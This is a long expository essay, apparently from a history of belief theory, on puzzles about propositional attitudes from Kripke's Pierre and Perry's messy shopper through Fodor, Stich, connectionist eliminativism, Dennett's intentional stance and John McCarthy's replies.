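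Since Pierre understands and sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie", we can say in French that he believes it. The philosopher Sider states the principle that if a sentence expresses a truth in its own language, any translation of it does too. So we can also say in English that Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he also understands and sincerely accepts the English sentence "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty. Yet he isn't irrational, and he couldn't discover his mistake by thought alone.

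Kripke wanted to show that puzzles like Mara's don't depend on substituting one name for another. The only substitution here was ordinary translation. He also gave a version without translation, in which Peter has heard of a politician called Paderewski and a pianist called Paderewski, and wrongly thinks they are two people. Peter accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the politician. A rule that compares only words can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because the sentence is the same in both.

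Russellians treat Pierre like Mara and say that he believes a proposition and its negation in different ways. Fregeans can say that he has two senses for one city, but they still have to explain which sense the English report "Pierre believes that London is pretty" picks out. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis held that it is true to report in English both that Pierre believes that London is pretty and that he believes that London is not pretty, but that Pierre believes neither of the propositions that "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" express. On a view like this, we might describe Pierre's French belief as the belief that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty, which could be true in a world where that name belonged to Bristol.

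Laurier argues that Kripke's cases are variants of Mates's puzzle or of Quine's problem about relational belief. If so, they add no new objection to propositions, but they show how easily the old ones arise.

The puzzles also arise for desire. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, has Pierre read one book that makes him want to visit Londres and another that makes him want not to visit London. The psychologist's attitude raises the same problem. Pierre would rate the city highly on a French questionnaire and badly on an English one, and if Peter had to rate Paderewski on a questionnaire, he would need to ask which Paderewski was meant. Printing the name of the attitude object works only if the respondent connects that name with the object in a single way.

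### "I am making a mess"

John Perry gave an example in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack to tell them they are making a mess. When he realises that he is that person, he stops to fix his sack. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed only when he came to believe something he would express by saying "I am making a mess".

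Replacing "I" with "John Perry" doesn't capture the new belief, because Perry might believe that John Perry was making a mess and have forgotten that he was John Perry. Any other name or description has the same problem, unless he also believes that *he* fits it, which brings back the first person.

This is awkward for all four rules. The worlds and Russellian rules don't distinguish the belief that John Perry is making a mess from the belief that made him stop. Carnap's rule would give "I am hungry" the same content whoever says it, though it may be true when Mara says it and false when her doctor does, so we have to add who is speaking. Frege thought each person has a way of thinking about himself that nobody else has. But then if Mara says "I have a rash" and her doctor believes her, it is hard to see how he believes the very thing she said.

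Perry's solution was to separate what someone believes from the state in which they believe it. If Mara and her doctor each think "I am hungry", they are in the same kind of state but believe different things, one about her and one about him. If Mara thinks "I am hungry" and the doctor thinks "She is hungry", they believe the same thing in different states. The state explains action, so two people who think "I am hungry" will both look for food. Putnam's Twin Earth story relies on a similar distinction between a person's inner state and what she believes.

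Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes de dicto and de se*, argued instead that the objects of the attitudes are properties. He observed that everyday speech gives the attitudes all sorts of objects. He could expect his cat Bruce, or winter, or to shovel snow. He agreed with most philosophers that the real objects were all of one kind, but they assumed that these were propositions. On Lewis's view, to believe something is to ascribe a property to yourself. The shopper ascribes to himself the property of making a mess.

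Lewis argued for this with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which god he is. If this is possible, each still has something to learn, and it can't be a proposition, since he already knows all the true ones.

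Ordinary beliefs fit the proposal too. When Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash, she ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where Zelin prevents a rash. Everyone in her world has that property if anyone does, which is why the belief doesn't seem to be about her. Similarly, if Mara wants her rash to go, she wants to have the property of being free of it, which explains why she reaches for her own medicine rather than somebody else's.

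Lewis's view handles action well but complicates agreement. Two patients who each think "I have a rash" now believe the same thing, even if only one of them is right. The property of having a rash isn't true or false, so we can no longer simply call what a person believes true. When the doctor believes Mara's report about her rash, he doesn't ascribe a rash to himself. Lewis can say that the doctor ascribes to himself something related, such as having a patient with a rash, but then it's no longer obvious that the doctor believes the same thing Mara said. Lewis also took a property to be the set of possible things that have it, so all necessary truths still had the same content.

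### Choosing a grain

Perhaps no single rule should be expected to do everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists four jobs that philosophers have given to propositions: being true or false, being what people believe, being what that-clauses refer to, and being what sentences mean. It quotes Lewis's suspicion that the notion is "a jumble of conflicting desiderata". (Daniel Dennett would set out three requirements of his own.)

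The meaning of a sentence seems to differ from the true-or-false thing a person believes when they accept it. Smith looks out of his window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes up in Madrid, remembers yesterday's forecast, and believes that it is raining there. The sentence "It is raining" arguably means the same in both cities, but Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they can't believe the same true-or-false thing.

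A pluralist can therefore choose a rule to suit the purpose. We can use the Russellian rule to count the patients who are right about what a drug does, ignoring which brand name they know. We need senses, or Perry's belief states, to predict whether Mara will open her cabinet. Sets of worlds may be fine-grained enough to describe what a dog expects when it hears a tin being opened, and a rule that compares sentences would be far too fine-grained.

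Mark Richard argued that the word "believes" has something like this flexibility. On his theory, the same words of ours can stand for different thoughts of Mara's in different conversations. "Mara believes that Ostrel prevents a rash" can therefore be false when we are discussing what she will do, and true when we are counting the patients who trust the drug. Richard here partly agrees with Quine, who also thought that the same report could be true on one occasion and false on another.

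A pluralist can't change rules partway through an argument, though. Suppose a researcher counts Mara among the patients who believe that this drug prevents a rash, which is correct under the Russellian rule. He knows that she has the drug at home and feels a rash coming on, so he predicts that she will take it. Instead, she goes to the pharmacy. His prediction failed because he based it on a belief counted under the Russellian rule, and predicting what she would do required a finer rule.

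## 1975 to 1990: Cognitive science adopts beliefs and desires

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor proposed distinguishing propositional attitudes by the symbols in a person's head, a rule fine-grained enough to predict Mara's trip to the pharmacy. His central claim was that having a propositional attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation" (quoted in Klempner 1997, *A Defense of Intentional Realism*).

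### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that people think in an inner code, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes as common to the whole species. He argued that nobody could learn a spoken language without already having a mental one. Suppose Mara's brain stores something like a sentence in this code that means Zelin prevents a rash. Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash if her brain uses the sentence as a premise in reasoning and as a guide to action. If her brain treated the same sentence as a goal, she would want Zelin to prevent a rash. Mara's relation to the sentence is "computational" because it depends on how her brain processes the sentence.

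This suited psychologists who had begun to model thinking as computation. A computer can derive "All As are C" from "All As are B" and "All Bs are C" by checking the shapes of the symbols, without any information about what A, B and C stand for. If the shapes correspond to the meanings in the right way, true premises always give a true conclusion. As Bogdan explains in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, Fodor thought that beliefs have their effects through their syntax (the form and arrangement of the symbols), and that this syntax reflects what the beliefs mean.

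Inner sentences would also explain how the parts of a belief are ordered. Russell couldn't explain how Othello's believing arranges the real Desdemona and the real Cassio, but a brain only has to arrange symbols for them. Fodor pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and took this as evidence that thoughts are built from reusable parts. Klempner agrees that our capacities for belief are systematic in this way, but denies that only inner sentences could explain it.

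Inner sentences explain substitution failures the same way Quine's quoted sentences do. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich (1983) compares inner sentences to writing on a blackboard, where one sentence can appear without the other. The theory can even account for Kripke's Peter, who has one English name for Paderewski but could have two inner names for him.

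### Otto's screen

Whether Mara and her doctor believe the same proposition now seems to depend on whether they have stored the same symbol. Fodor picked out inner sentences by the speech they cause. To believe that it's raining is to have stored the type of inner sentence that typically leads English speakers to say "It's raining" when they want to say what they believe. If Otto, who speaks only German, believes that it's raining, he has an inner sentence of the same type. But we need to know what makes a symbol in Otto's head the same type as a symbol in ours.

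Stich imagines that everyone has a tiny screen in their head that shows their beliefs in what looks like English. When it snows, Otto's screen shows "It's raining", and he says "Es schneit". He opens his umbrella only when the screen shows "It's snowing". The screen also shows "Rain is white". Otto clearly believes that it's snowing when his screen shows "It's raining", so sentences of the same shape in two heads can be different beliefs.

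If we can choose a different translation for each person, we can say that the shape "rain" stands for snow in Otto's head, but we can also make it stand for sleet or anything else. We need some limit on which translations are correct. We could require the two symbols to play the same part in each person's reasoning and behaviour. We could instead require them to have the same meaning, but then we would again have to ask when two contents are the same.

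The problem is much less serious within one mind, because the same processes read all the symbols. Inner sentences are therefore more useful for explaining why Mara ignores the tablet than for counting how many patients share her belief.

### Twin Earth

Two people's symbols may be about different things even if they play the same part in their heads. Hilary Putnam argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) with a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call it "water", and it looks and tastes the same. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

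Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth who is identical to him except for the H₂O in Oscar's body. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his double says it he refers to XYZ. So what they refer to depends on more than what is in their heads. Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, but Tyler Burge and others extended it to beliefs. If Oscar and his double both guess that "water contains hydrogen", Oscar is right and his double may be wrong, which suggests that they believe different things.

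But the difference seems irrelevant to psychological explanations of behaviour. Suppose Mara has a double whose "Zelin" is a different compound with the same effects. Both women will walk to the pharmacy, ask for "Zelin" and swallow what they get.

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, argued that psychology should sort mental states by what is in the head, because mental processes respond only to the form of inner symbols, and not to whether they are true or what they refer to. He called this the formality condition. His example was Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions about toy blocks and followed instructions to move them. There were no blocks, so Fodor said that the machine "dreams that it's a robot". Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks existed, and the program worked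 just as well.

Fodor supported the proposal with cases like Quine's Ralph, in which what someone does depends on how they think of a person and not just on who the person is. But sorting states this way departs from how we ordinarily count beliefs. It groups together everyone who thinks "I'm ill", whether or not they are right, as Perry's belief states do. Fodor recommended using both ways of counting, his own to explain behaviour and the ordinary one to preserve the link between belief and truth. He also accepted that his approach allowed no psychology of knowledge, because whether someone knows something depends on whether it is true.

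Fodor considered adding a second kind of psychology to study how symbols are connected to the world, but thought it would never be practical. He argued that to state laws about thoughts of salt, for example, we would need a scientific description of salt, so psychology would have to wait for chemistry and the other sciences to finish. This seems too pessimistic, because Davidson and Jaccard could study women's attitudes to the pill without waiting for a complete pharmacology of it.

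The right way to sort mental states probably depends on what we want to explain. What is in Mara's head is enough to explain why she asks for "Zelin". To explain why patients who trust Zelin get fewer rashes than patients who trust a useless drug, we have to mention the drugs. Fodor later tried to define a "narrow content" that Oscar and his double share. It gives a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth, but isn't about any particular liquid on its own. It was hard to say what someone with a narrow content believes, and by the mid-1990s Fodor had decided that psychology could do without it.

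Stich thought the everyday notion of belief depends partly on what a person's words refer to, but Hewson tested people's judgments and reported that they favour a narrow notion, which does not depend on reference.

### Mrs T

Stich used a different example to show that a symbol's causal role in the head doesn't settle which belief it is. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of his book, he describes Mrs T, whom his family employed when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she still often talked about it in her sixties. Then she gradually lost her memory. Some weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

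Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. But if her illness had only erased memories and left her reasoning intact, her inner sentence about McKinley would still be there. If we restored her other beliefs, it would interact with them as before, leading her to conclude that McKinley was dead. So if we identify a belief by how it would interact with other possible beliefs, she still has it. Stich concluded that what someone believes depends partly on what else they believe, a view called holism.

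He noticed the same thing in his eight-year-old son, who would say that E = mc². If the boy became a physicist and said it again ten years later, the inner sentence might hardly have changed, but we would be reluctant to say that he had held the same belief all along.

Stich thought that Mrs T didn't stop believing that McKinley was assassinated at any particular point, but that her belief gradually became less like ours. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he developed this into an account of what belief reports mean. When we say "Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash", we mean roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "Zelin prevents a rash". The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to.

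Which kind of similarity matters depends on the conversation. If we ask whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba, the answer is Canada when the topic is climate and Cuba when it is politics. Similarly, suppose two quiz show producers want to keep little Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right, but if someone needed Alice to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to say that she doesn't know it.

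If Stich is right, the question of how many patients believe that Zelin prevents a rash has no single answer. A marketing department might count everyone who would buy it for that purpose, while a medical school might count only those who know what a rash is and roughly what a drug does. A researcher could choose one standard and keep to it, as Ajzen and Fishbein did with attitude objects. But Stich thought serious psychology should avoid a notion that depends so much on the user's interests and on how closely other people resemble the user. He recommended describing inner symbols by their causal roles and leaving out what they mean.

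The case against causal-role accounts rests mostly on our reactions to stories, and Stich warned that these reactions change with how one frames the question. Mrs T is a persuasive example, but she had forgotten nearly everything connected with assassination. It's much less obvious that Mara's belief about Zelin would change if she forgot who makes it.

### Fodor's answer to holism

Holism would make a psychology of beliefs much less useful. If hardly any two people shared a belief, Fodor's generalisation about people who want P and believe that P won't come about without Q would still be true, but we could rarely use what we learned from one patient's belief to predict what another would do.

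In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor looked at how people get from cases like Mrs T's to holism. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some of a person's other beliefs help to determine what a given belief is.
2. There is no principled way to separate the beliefs that do this from the ones that don't.
3. So all of a person's other beliefs help to determine what it is.

The second premise comes from Quine's attack on analytic truths. If there were any, we could say that only beliefs in those truths matter, so believing that assassinated people die would matter but believing that McKinley was a Republican wouldn't. Fodor agreed with Quine that we can't make this distinction. He avoided the conclusion that all the other beliefs matter by rejecting the first premise and holding that none of them do.

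He then needed something else to give symbols their meanings, and proposed their causal connections with things in the world. To a first approximation, a symbol means *horse* if horses cause people to use it in thought. This can't be quite right, because a cow seen on a dark night can cause the same symbol, which would then mean *horse or cow*. Fodor's solution was that cows cause the symbol only because horses do, while horses would still cause it even if cows didn't, so the symbol means only *horse*.

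A defender of Fodor can agree that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She had forgotten so much that assassinations may no longer have been able to bring the symbol to her mind. If so, the symbol no longer meant *assassination*. On this account, her other beliefs had kept the symbol connected to assassinations without being part of its meaning. It is less clear how the account applies to symbols for things that don't exist, or for things that nobody can recognise without a theory.

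The causal account also explains how Mara and her doctor can share a belief, since their symbols for Zelin are connected to the same drug even if they know different things about it. But it brings back the difficulty with two names. Mara's inner symbols for Zelin and Ostrel are also connected to the same drug, so they would seem to mean the same thing.

Fodor responded by expanding the belief relation, which he came to treat as relating a person, a symbol, the symbol's functional role and a proposition. Mara's two possible beliefs would involve the same proposition but different symbols, so we can use the proposition to count people as agreeing and the symbols to predict behaviour. It is less clear what the functional role does. If it helps determine the proposition, the argument for holism could arise again. If it instead helps determine what the symbol causes, the symbol's form alone does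 not determine this, and the formality condition needs changing.

### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Fodor and Stich both worked with a picture in which beliefs are separate items in the head. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small artificial neural network, Network A, that stores information differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it on 16 coded sentences, of which ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in the training set.

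They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". B's connection strengths differed from A's throughout the network, and Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of B that corresponded to the extra proposition. In older models of memory, which store each proposition as a separate item, B would be A with one more item. Networks like A and B instead store each proposition across many connections, each of which helps to store many propositions.

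Ramsey and colleagues argued that this conflicts with how we ordinarily think about beliefs. We say that Henry has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also think that one belief or desire can cause an action while another does nothing. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and wants to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. Perhaps only the second desire made her go there today. We can't tell this just by asking whether she would have gone without it, because the desire to send e-mail might then have made her go. So the two desires seem separate, one active and the other idle. In a network like A, it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was active, since nearly all the connections contribute to every answer.

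They also argued that "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a scientifically useful kind of person, because indefinitely many networks could store that information while having nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units and connections. They concluded that if human memory works like this, and the network describes the psychology rather than just the wiring underneath it, then beliefs do not exist.

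One objection is that we can learn little about people from a network that handles 17 sentences. Henry needs to be told only once where the keys are, whereas the network had to be retrained. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that they hadn't shown that human memory is like Network A, but said they didn't need to.

Other critics looked for beliefs inside the network. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern of activity, and perhaps that pattern is the belief. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions aren't separate enough, because the same connections support all of them, and one can't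 be active while the others are idle.

They admitted that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. (Researchers now use probes to look for something like this in language models.) Andy Clark also pointed out that networks with different connections can group their inputs in similar ways, so they may have something in common at a higher level of description.

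Some philosophers denied that the ordinary notion of belief requires any particular kind of storage. Bogdan argued that commonsense psychology is a practice of sharing information about one another and makes no claims about the mind's internal design. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan drew a comparison with quantum physics, which doesn't support our everyday picture of tables and chairs but doesn't show that they don't exist. Daniel Dennett also thought that people could have beliefs without a separate inner sentence for each one.

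These replies are convincing about Henry's keys, since we can say he forgot where they were without taking a view on how his brain stored their location. They are less convincing about Alice, because if only one of her desires made her go to the office, something in her must make that true. So far the critics had mostly argued that this needn't be a stored sentence, without saying what else it could be. The replacement proposal needs an answer too, because it recommends changing one of Mara's beliefs and predicting what she will do differently.

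### Doing without beliefs

Paul Churchland had already proposed explaining people without beliefs and desires. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) argued that our everyday way of explaining one another is a theory, "folk psychology", made up of rough laws connecting circumstances, inner states and behaviour. Like any theory, it could be false. If it is badly wrong, beliefs and desires may not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, turned out not to exist.

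Churchland thought that folk psychology explained little about sleep, mental illness or learning, had barely improved since the ancient Greeks, and didn't fit well with what neuroscientists knew about the brain. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace it.

Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (1985). They saw no reason to expect a theory of why people act to explain sleep too. They also argued that folk psychology had developed, since people now readily explain behaviour by unconscious beliefs and motives, and experimental psychologists have extended the same kind of explanation. They thought Churchland and Stich both demanded too neat a fit between beliefs and events in the brain. A belief, they argued, might be a complicated event spread across many parts of the brain and still cause what we do.

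Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he described don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that there was no general rule for when a theory is so wrong that the things it describes don't exist, and called it a judgment call. The older arguments for eliminativism also assumed that a word refers only to what fits the theory behind it. *The Belief Illusion* (2015), which tries to revive eliminativism, reports that William Lycan and Stich himself had pointed out this weakness. If "belief" works the way Putnam thought "water" does, it may refer to some state even if we were wrong about much of that state's nature.

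Eliminativism would threaten the attitude construct less than it would threaten the construct's proposed replacement. A network like A could learn to rate each medicine, and the rating could help predict what a patient buys even if nothing inside the network corresponded to an individual belief. Fishbein's sum would be harder to keep, since each b is supposed to be the strength of one belief.

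## 1980 to 2007: Dennett's warning and the replies to it

Daniel Dennett didn't think beliefs had to be separate items in the head, so a network without such items was no threat to his view. He was more concerned about cognitive scientists, who had adopted the phrase "propositional attitude" from philosophy and might reasonably have expected philosophers to have a theory to go with it. In *Beyond belief*, Dennett (1982) warned them that there was no settled theory.

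Five years later, in their encyclopedia article *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) still found "a striking lack of received wisdom" on what makes a mental state about something. Philosophers agreed on what the problems were, but not on how to solve them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about what propositional attitudes are.

### What comes with the phrase

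Dennett and Haugeland describe three ways in which believing differs from an ordinary relation such as sitting next to someone. Jones would be the same man whoever sat next to him, but a belief about a frog can't become a belief about a house and remain the same belief. You can't sit next to something that doesn't exist, but you can want a two-ton diamond when there are none. And substituting another name for the same person or thing can make a true belief report false, but not a true report of who is sitting next to whom.

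Dennett and Haugeland treat the other two differences as versions of that failure. "Santa Claus" and "Poseidon" both refer to nothing, but believing that Santa Claus is generous is different from believing that Poseidon is generous.

They conclude that any theory that needs phrases like "believes that" and "desires that" faces the problem of making sense of them. These phrases are hard to avoid. Behaviourists tried to describe only stimuli and responses, but sometimes ended up defining the stimulus as the *perceived* stimulus and the response as the *intended* effect.

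### Three requirements

In *Beyond belief*, Dennett listed three things that philosophers wanted from propositions:

- A proposition has a fixed truth value, so if one is true and another false, they are different propositions.
- Propositions are made up of intensions. An intension is roughly a word's meaning, which determines what the word applies to. "Jocasta" and "Oedipus's mother" pick out the same woman through different intensions, so believing that it would be good to marry Jocasta differs from believing that it would be good to marry Oedipus's mother.
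- A mind can grasp a proposition.

Frege's contents were supposed to satisfy all three, but Dennett doubted that anything could. Putnam's Twin Earth story shows why. If what someone grasps depends only on what is inside them, Oscar and his double grasp the same thing when they make their guess about water. But one guess may be true and the other false, so a proposition with a fixed truth value can't be what they both grasp.

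The other candidates are no better. A set of possible worlds has a fixed truth value, but it isn't made up of intensions, and a five-year-old can't grasp the set that is supposed to be the content of Gödel's theorem. Russell's complexes of objects and properties don't distinguish Zelin from Ostrel. A mind can easily have Fodor's inner sentences, but Oscar and his double have the same sentence with different truth values.

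The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that what someone grasps depends only on what is inside them. If it depends partly on their surroundings, two people could be alike on the inside and still grasp different things. Tyler Burge's extension of Putnam's argument to beliefs fits well with this reply. The reply saves propositions, but not the link to behaviour that psychologists wanted from graspability. They wanted people who grasp the same things to behave alike, and people who grasp different things to differ in some way that could show up in behaviour.

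### The intentional stance

Dennett's own account of belief begins with predicting behaviour rather than with propositions. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he discussed systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981) he made this a criterion. Something really is a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably, in many different situations, by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

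He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, where we use the laws of physics, and the design stance, where we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended. We take the design stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. To take the intentional stance towards Mara, we treat her as rational and work out what she ought to believe and want, given her situation. We then predict that she will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

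Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to start with all the truths that matter to her and that her experience has put her in a position to learn. She has taken Zelin for years, so we attribute to her the belief that it prevents her rash. Nothing has shown her that Ostrel is the same drug, so we don't attribute that belief, and we correctly predict that she will walk to the pharmacy. False beliefs need a special explanation. If she thinks Ostrel is a sleeping pill, it may be because she correctly believes that a usually reliable friend said so.

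Dennett doubted "very much" that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs. He guessed that if someone did, fewer than ten percent of a person's beliefs would fall outside his rule, but this is hard to check without such a method. He thought language makes beliefs and desires look more clear-cut than they are. If you order baked beans and the waiter asks "How many?", you may have to name a number, though you had none in mind. Similarly, Mara's opinion of Zelin may have been vaguer than the sentence she ticks on a questionnaire.

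Dennett linked this vagueness to Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replied that Dennett didn't need this link. Sentences have separately meaningful parts in a way that thoughts don't, so a sentence's meaning could be quite definite even if its speaker's thought is not. This seems right, and it means that psychologists can share Dennett's doubts about counting beliefs without accepting Quine's view of language.

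The intentional stance also makes no assumptions about how a person or machine works inside. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes Dennett's example of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes model Mary's as closely as we like, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a very different method. Sally may hesitate or make mistakes where Mary wouldn't, but attributing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well, so on Dennett's view all three have the same beliefs. People would then still have beliefs even if human memory turned out to work like Ramsey and colleagues' networks. But if Alice had two reasons to go to her office and only one of them made her go, we can't tell which from an interpretation that predicts the trip equally well from either.

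Critics have also asked whether beliefs on this account are real. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations even though no special particle is found there. In *Real Patterns*, he notes with amusement that some philosophers objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. The comparison is weaker as a guide to telling beliefs apart, because physicists can calculate exactly where a centre of gravity is and nobody has an equally exact way to locate a belief.

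Another worry is that Dennett idealizes rationality. He starts by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply, and then lowers the standard as circumstances require. This raises a problem in the earlier example of the student who understands Gödel's theorem but hasn't seen a proof. Dennett can say we only need to attribute the implications that matter to what she is doing now. But if she is sitting an exam on the theorem, those implications matter a great deal, and we have to know which ones she has worked out. Stich thought Dennett's account would be better without idealized rationality.

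### Mara's notional world

Suppose we want to describe what is in Mara's mind without bringing in facts about her surroundings that she doesn't know. In *Beyond belief*, Dennett proposed describing her notional world, a kind of fictional world that a theorist makes up to capture how things are from her point of view. To find it, we ask what sort of environment she would be best suited to, given how she is now.

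Mara's notional world contains a drug called Zelin that prevents rashes, and a separate drug called Ostrel that she knows nothing about. In that world, it makes sense for her to leave the Ostrel in the cabinet and go out for Zelin. Pierre's notional world has two cities where the real world has one, and Ralph's has one man in a brown hat and another at the beach. Oscar and his double have the same notional world, although they live on different planets.

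This is a neat way to describe all these cases, and it doesn't require us to find sentences in anyone's head. But it is less clear about when two people share a belief. Mara's doctor has a notional world where Zelin has a molecular structure and he is not the one with the rash. To say that they agree about Zelin, we have to match the drug in her world with the drug in his.

In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded page by page to a draft of the essay. He was more optimistic than Dennett about matching people's worlds. In his example, you believe that salt is sodium chloride because you heard it, indirectly, from a chemist. The chemist learned it in grade school, at your level, and never noticed the fact changing as he learned more. Stich had the opposite reaction to his son's "E = mc²". The difference may be that a child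 can already use the fact about salt, for instance to recognise salt, but could only repeat Einstein's equation.

McCarthy also questioned whether notional worlds must be consistent. Someone may wonder whether 189 is prime, but 189 is 9 × 21, so it isn't prime in any complete possible world. McCarthy suggested that notional worlds are partial. A partial world could include the claim that 189 is prime and leave out anything about 9 × 21, even though we couldn't fill in the rest without a contradiction. This helps with the student and Gödel's theorem, but a partial world is rather like a list of claims, so we would again have to say when two lists make the same claims.

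### Doing without a rule of identity

McCarthy liked the idea of notional worlds, but told Dennett to introduce them on page 5 instead of page 50, since fifty pages on the faults of other theories would bore readers. He disagreed with the assumption, behind much of the criticism, that we need definite criteria for when two propositions are the same. He thought such criteria only lead "people into mischief".

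He thought philosophers had confused a proposition with the set of possible worlds it determines. A proposition can have properties besides determining that set, so "2 + 2 = 4" and Gödel's theorem could determine the same set and still be different propositions.

McCarthy similarly said that different equivalence relations between computer programs are useful for different purposes. If two programs both alphabetize lists of names but one takes much longer, they are equivalent for someone who cares only about the result, but not for someone waiting for it. He complained that computer scientists define an equivalence for one purpose and then treat it as "the notion of equivalence".

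We can say the same about beliefs, as pluralists about the rules for content do. Doing so means rejecting Quine's demand for a single standard, but a researcher who wants to count beliefs still has to choose one for that count.

McCarthy wanted to choose among kinds of proposition by taking the design stance. In 1988 he asked whether we could usefully build a robot whose propositions met all three of Dennett's requirements, and he thought that we largely could. For graspability, the robot could store its beliefs as sentences in memory. For intensions, it could use a logical language McCarthy had developed, which has separate terms for things and for concepts of things. If we write concepts with capital letters and use "denot" for the thing a concept stands for, a robot in Mara's position would satisfy:

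denot(Zelin) = denot(Ostrel), but Zelin ≠ Ostrel

The robot can then store that Zelin prevents a rash without storing that Ostrel does, although both concepts stand for one drug.

Truth values are harder because of Twin Earth, where a substance called XYZ takes the place of water. A robot built to recognise water would wrongly report "This is water" if somebody secretly moved it there. McCarthy wasn't worried, since XYZ behaves like water and the robot would still achieve its goals. He also pointed out that chemistry doesn't allow a substance that a layman couldn't tell from water, though he said gold is easier to fake.

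The chemical point doesn't get rid of the problem, because there are real cases like Twin Earth. Dennett and Haugeland describe an American vending machine that detects quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which the US mint struck from the same stock between 1966 and 1984. The machine can't distinguish the two coins. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but after the move the mistake is accepting an American quarter. This is because the owners now use the machine to detect quarter-balboas, though nothing inside it has changed.

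McCarthy handles this better in his other reply. The robot's builders can treat all its beliefs as relative to a context, such as life on Earth, within which a proposition has a fixed truth value. If the robot ends up somewhere else and runs into contradictions, it keeps as many of its old beliefs as its new experience allows.

This shows that Dennett's three requirements can work together in a limited environment, but not that human beliefs meet them. A robot's builders know what its symbols are for because they decided it, whereas psychologists have to find out what Mara's are for.

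### Could another interpretation fit?

Sentences found in a robot's memory, or in Mara's head, might have more than one interpretation. In his draft, Dennett suggested that we could disguise what an autobiography is about with simple tricks, such as swapping the first and third person. McCarthy replied that changing the names would work, but swapping "I" and "he" probably wouldn't, because a long text has too many features that show which is which. If the author wrote "I said, 'I won't go'", replacing every "I" with "he" changes who won't go.

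McCarthy was thinking of codebreaking. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, includes a formula from Claude Shannon for how much coded text it takes before there is likely to be only one sensible way to decode it:

U = log₂K / R

Here K is the number of possible keys, and R is the redundancy of the language, which measures how predictable its letters are. A code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so log₂K is about 88. The redundancy of English is roughly 3.2 bits per letter, so U is about 28 letters. Once a message is much longer than that, two keys are very unlikely to both turn it into good English.

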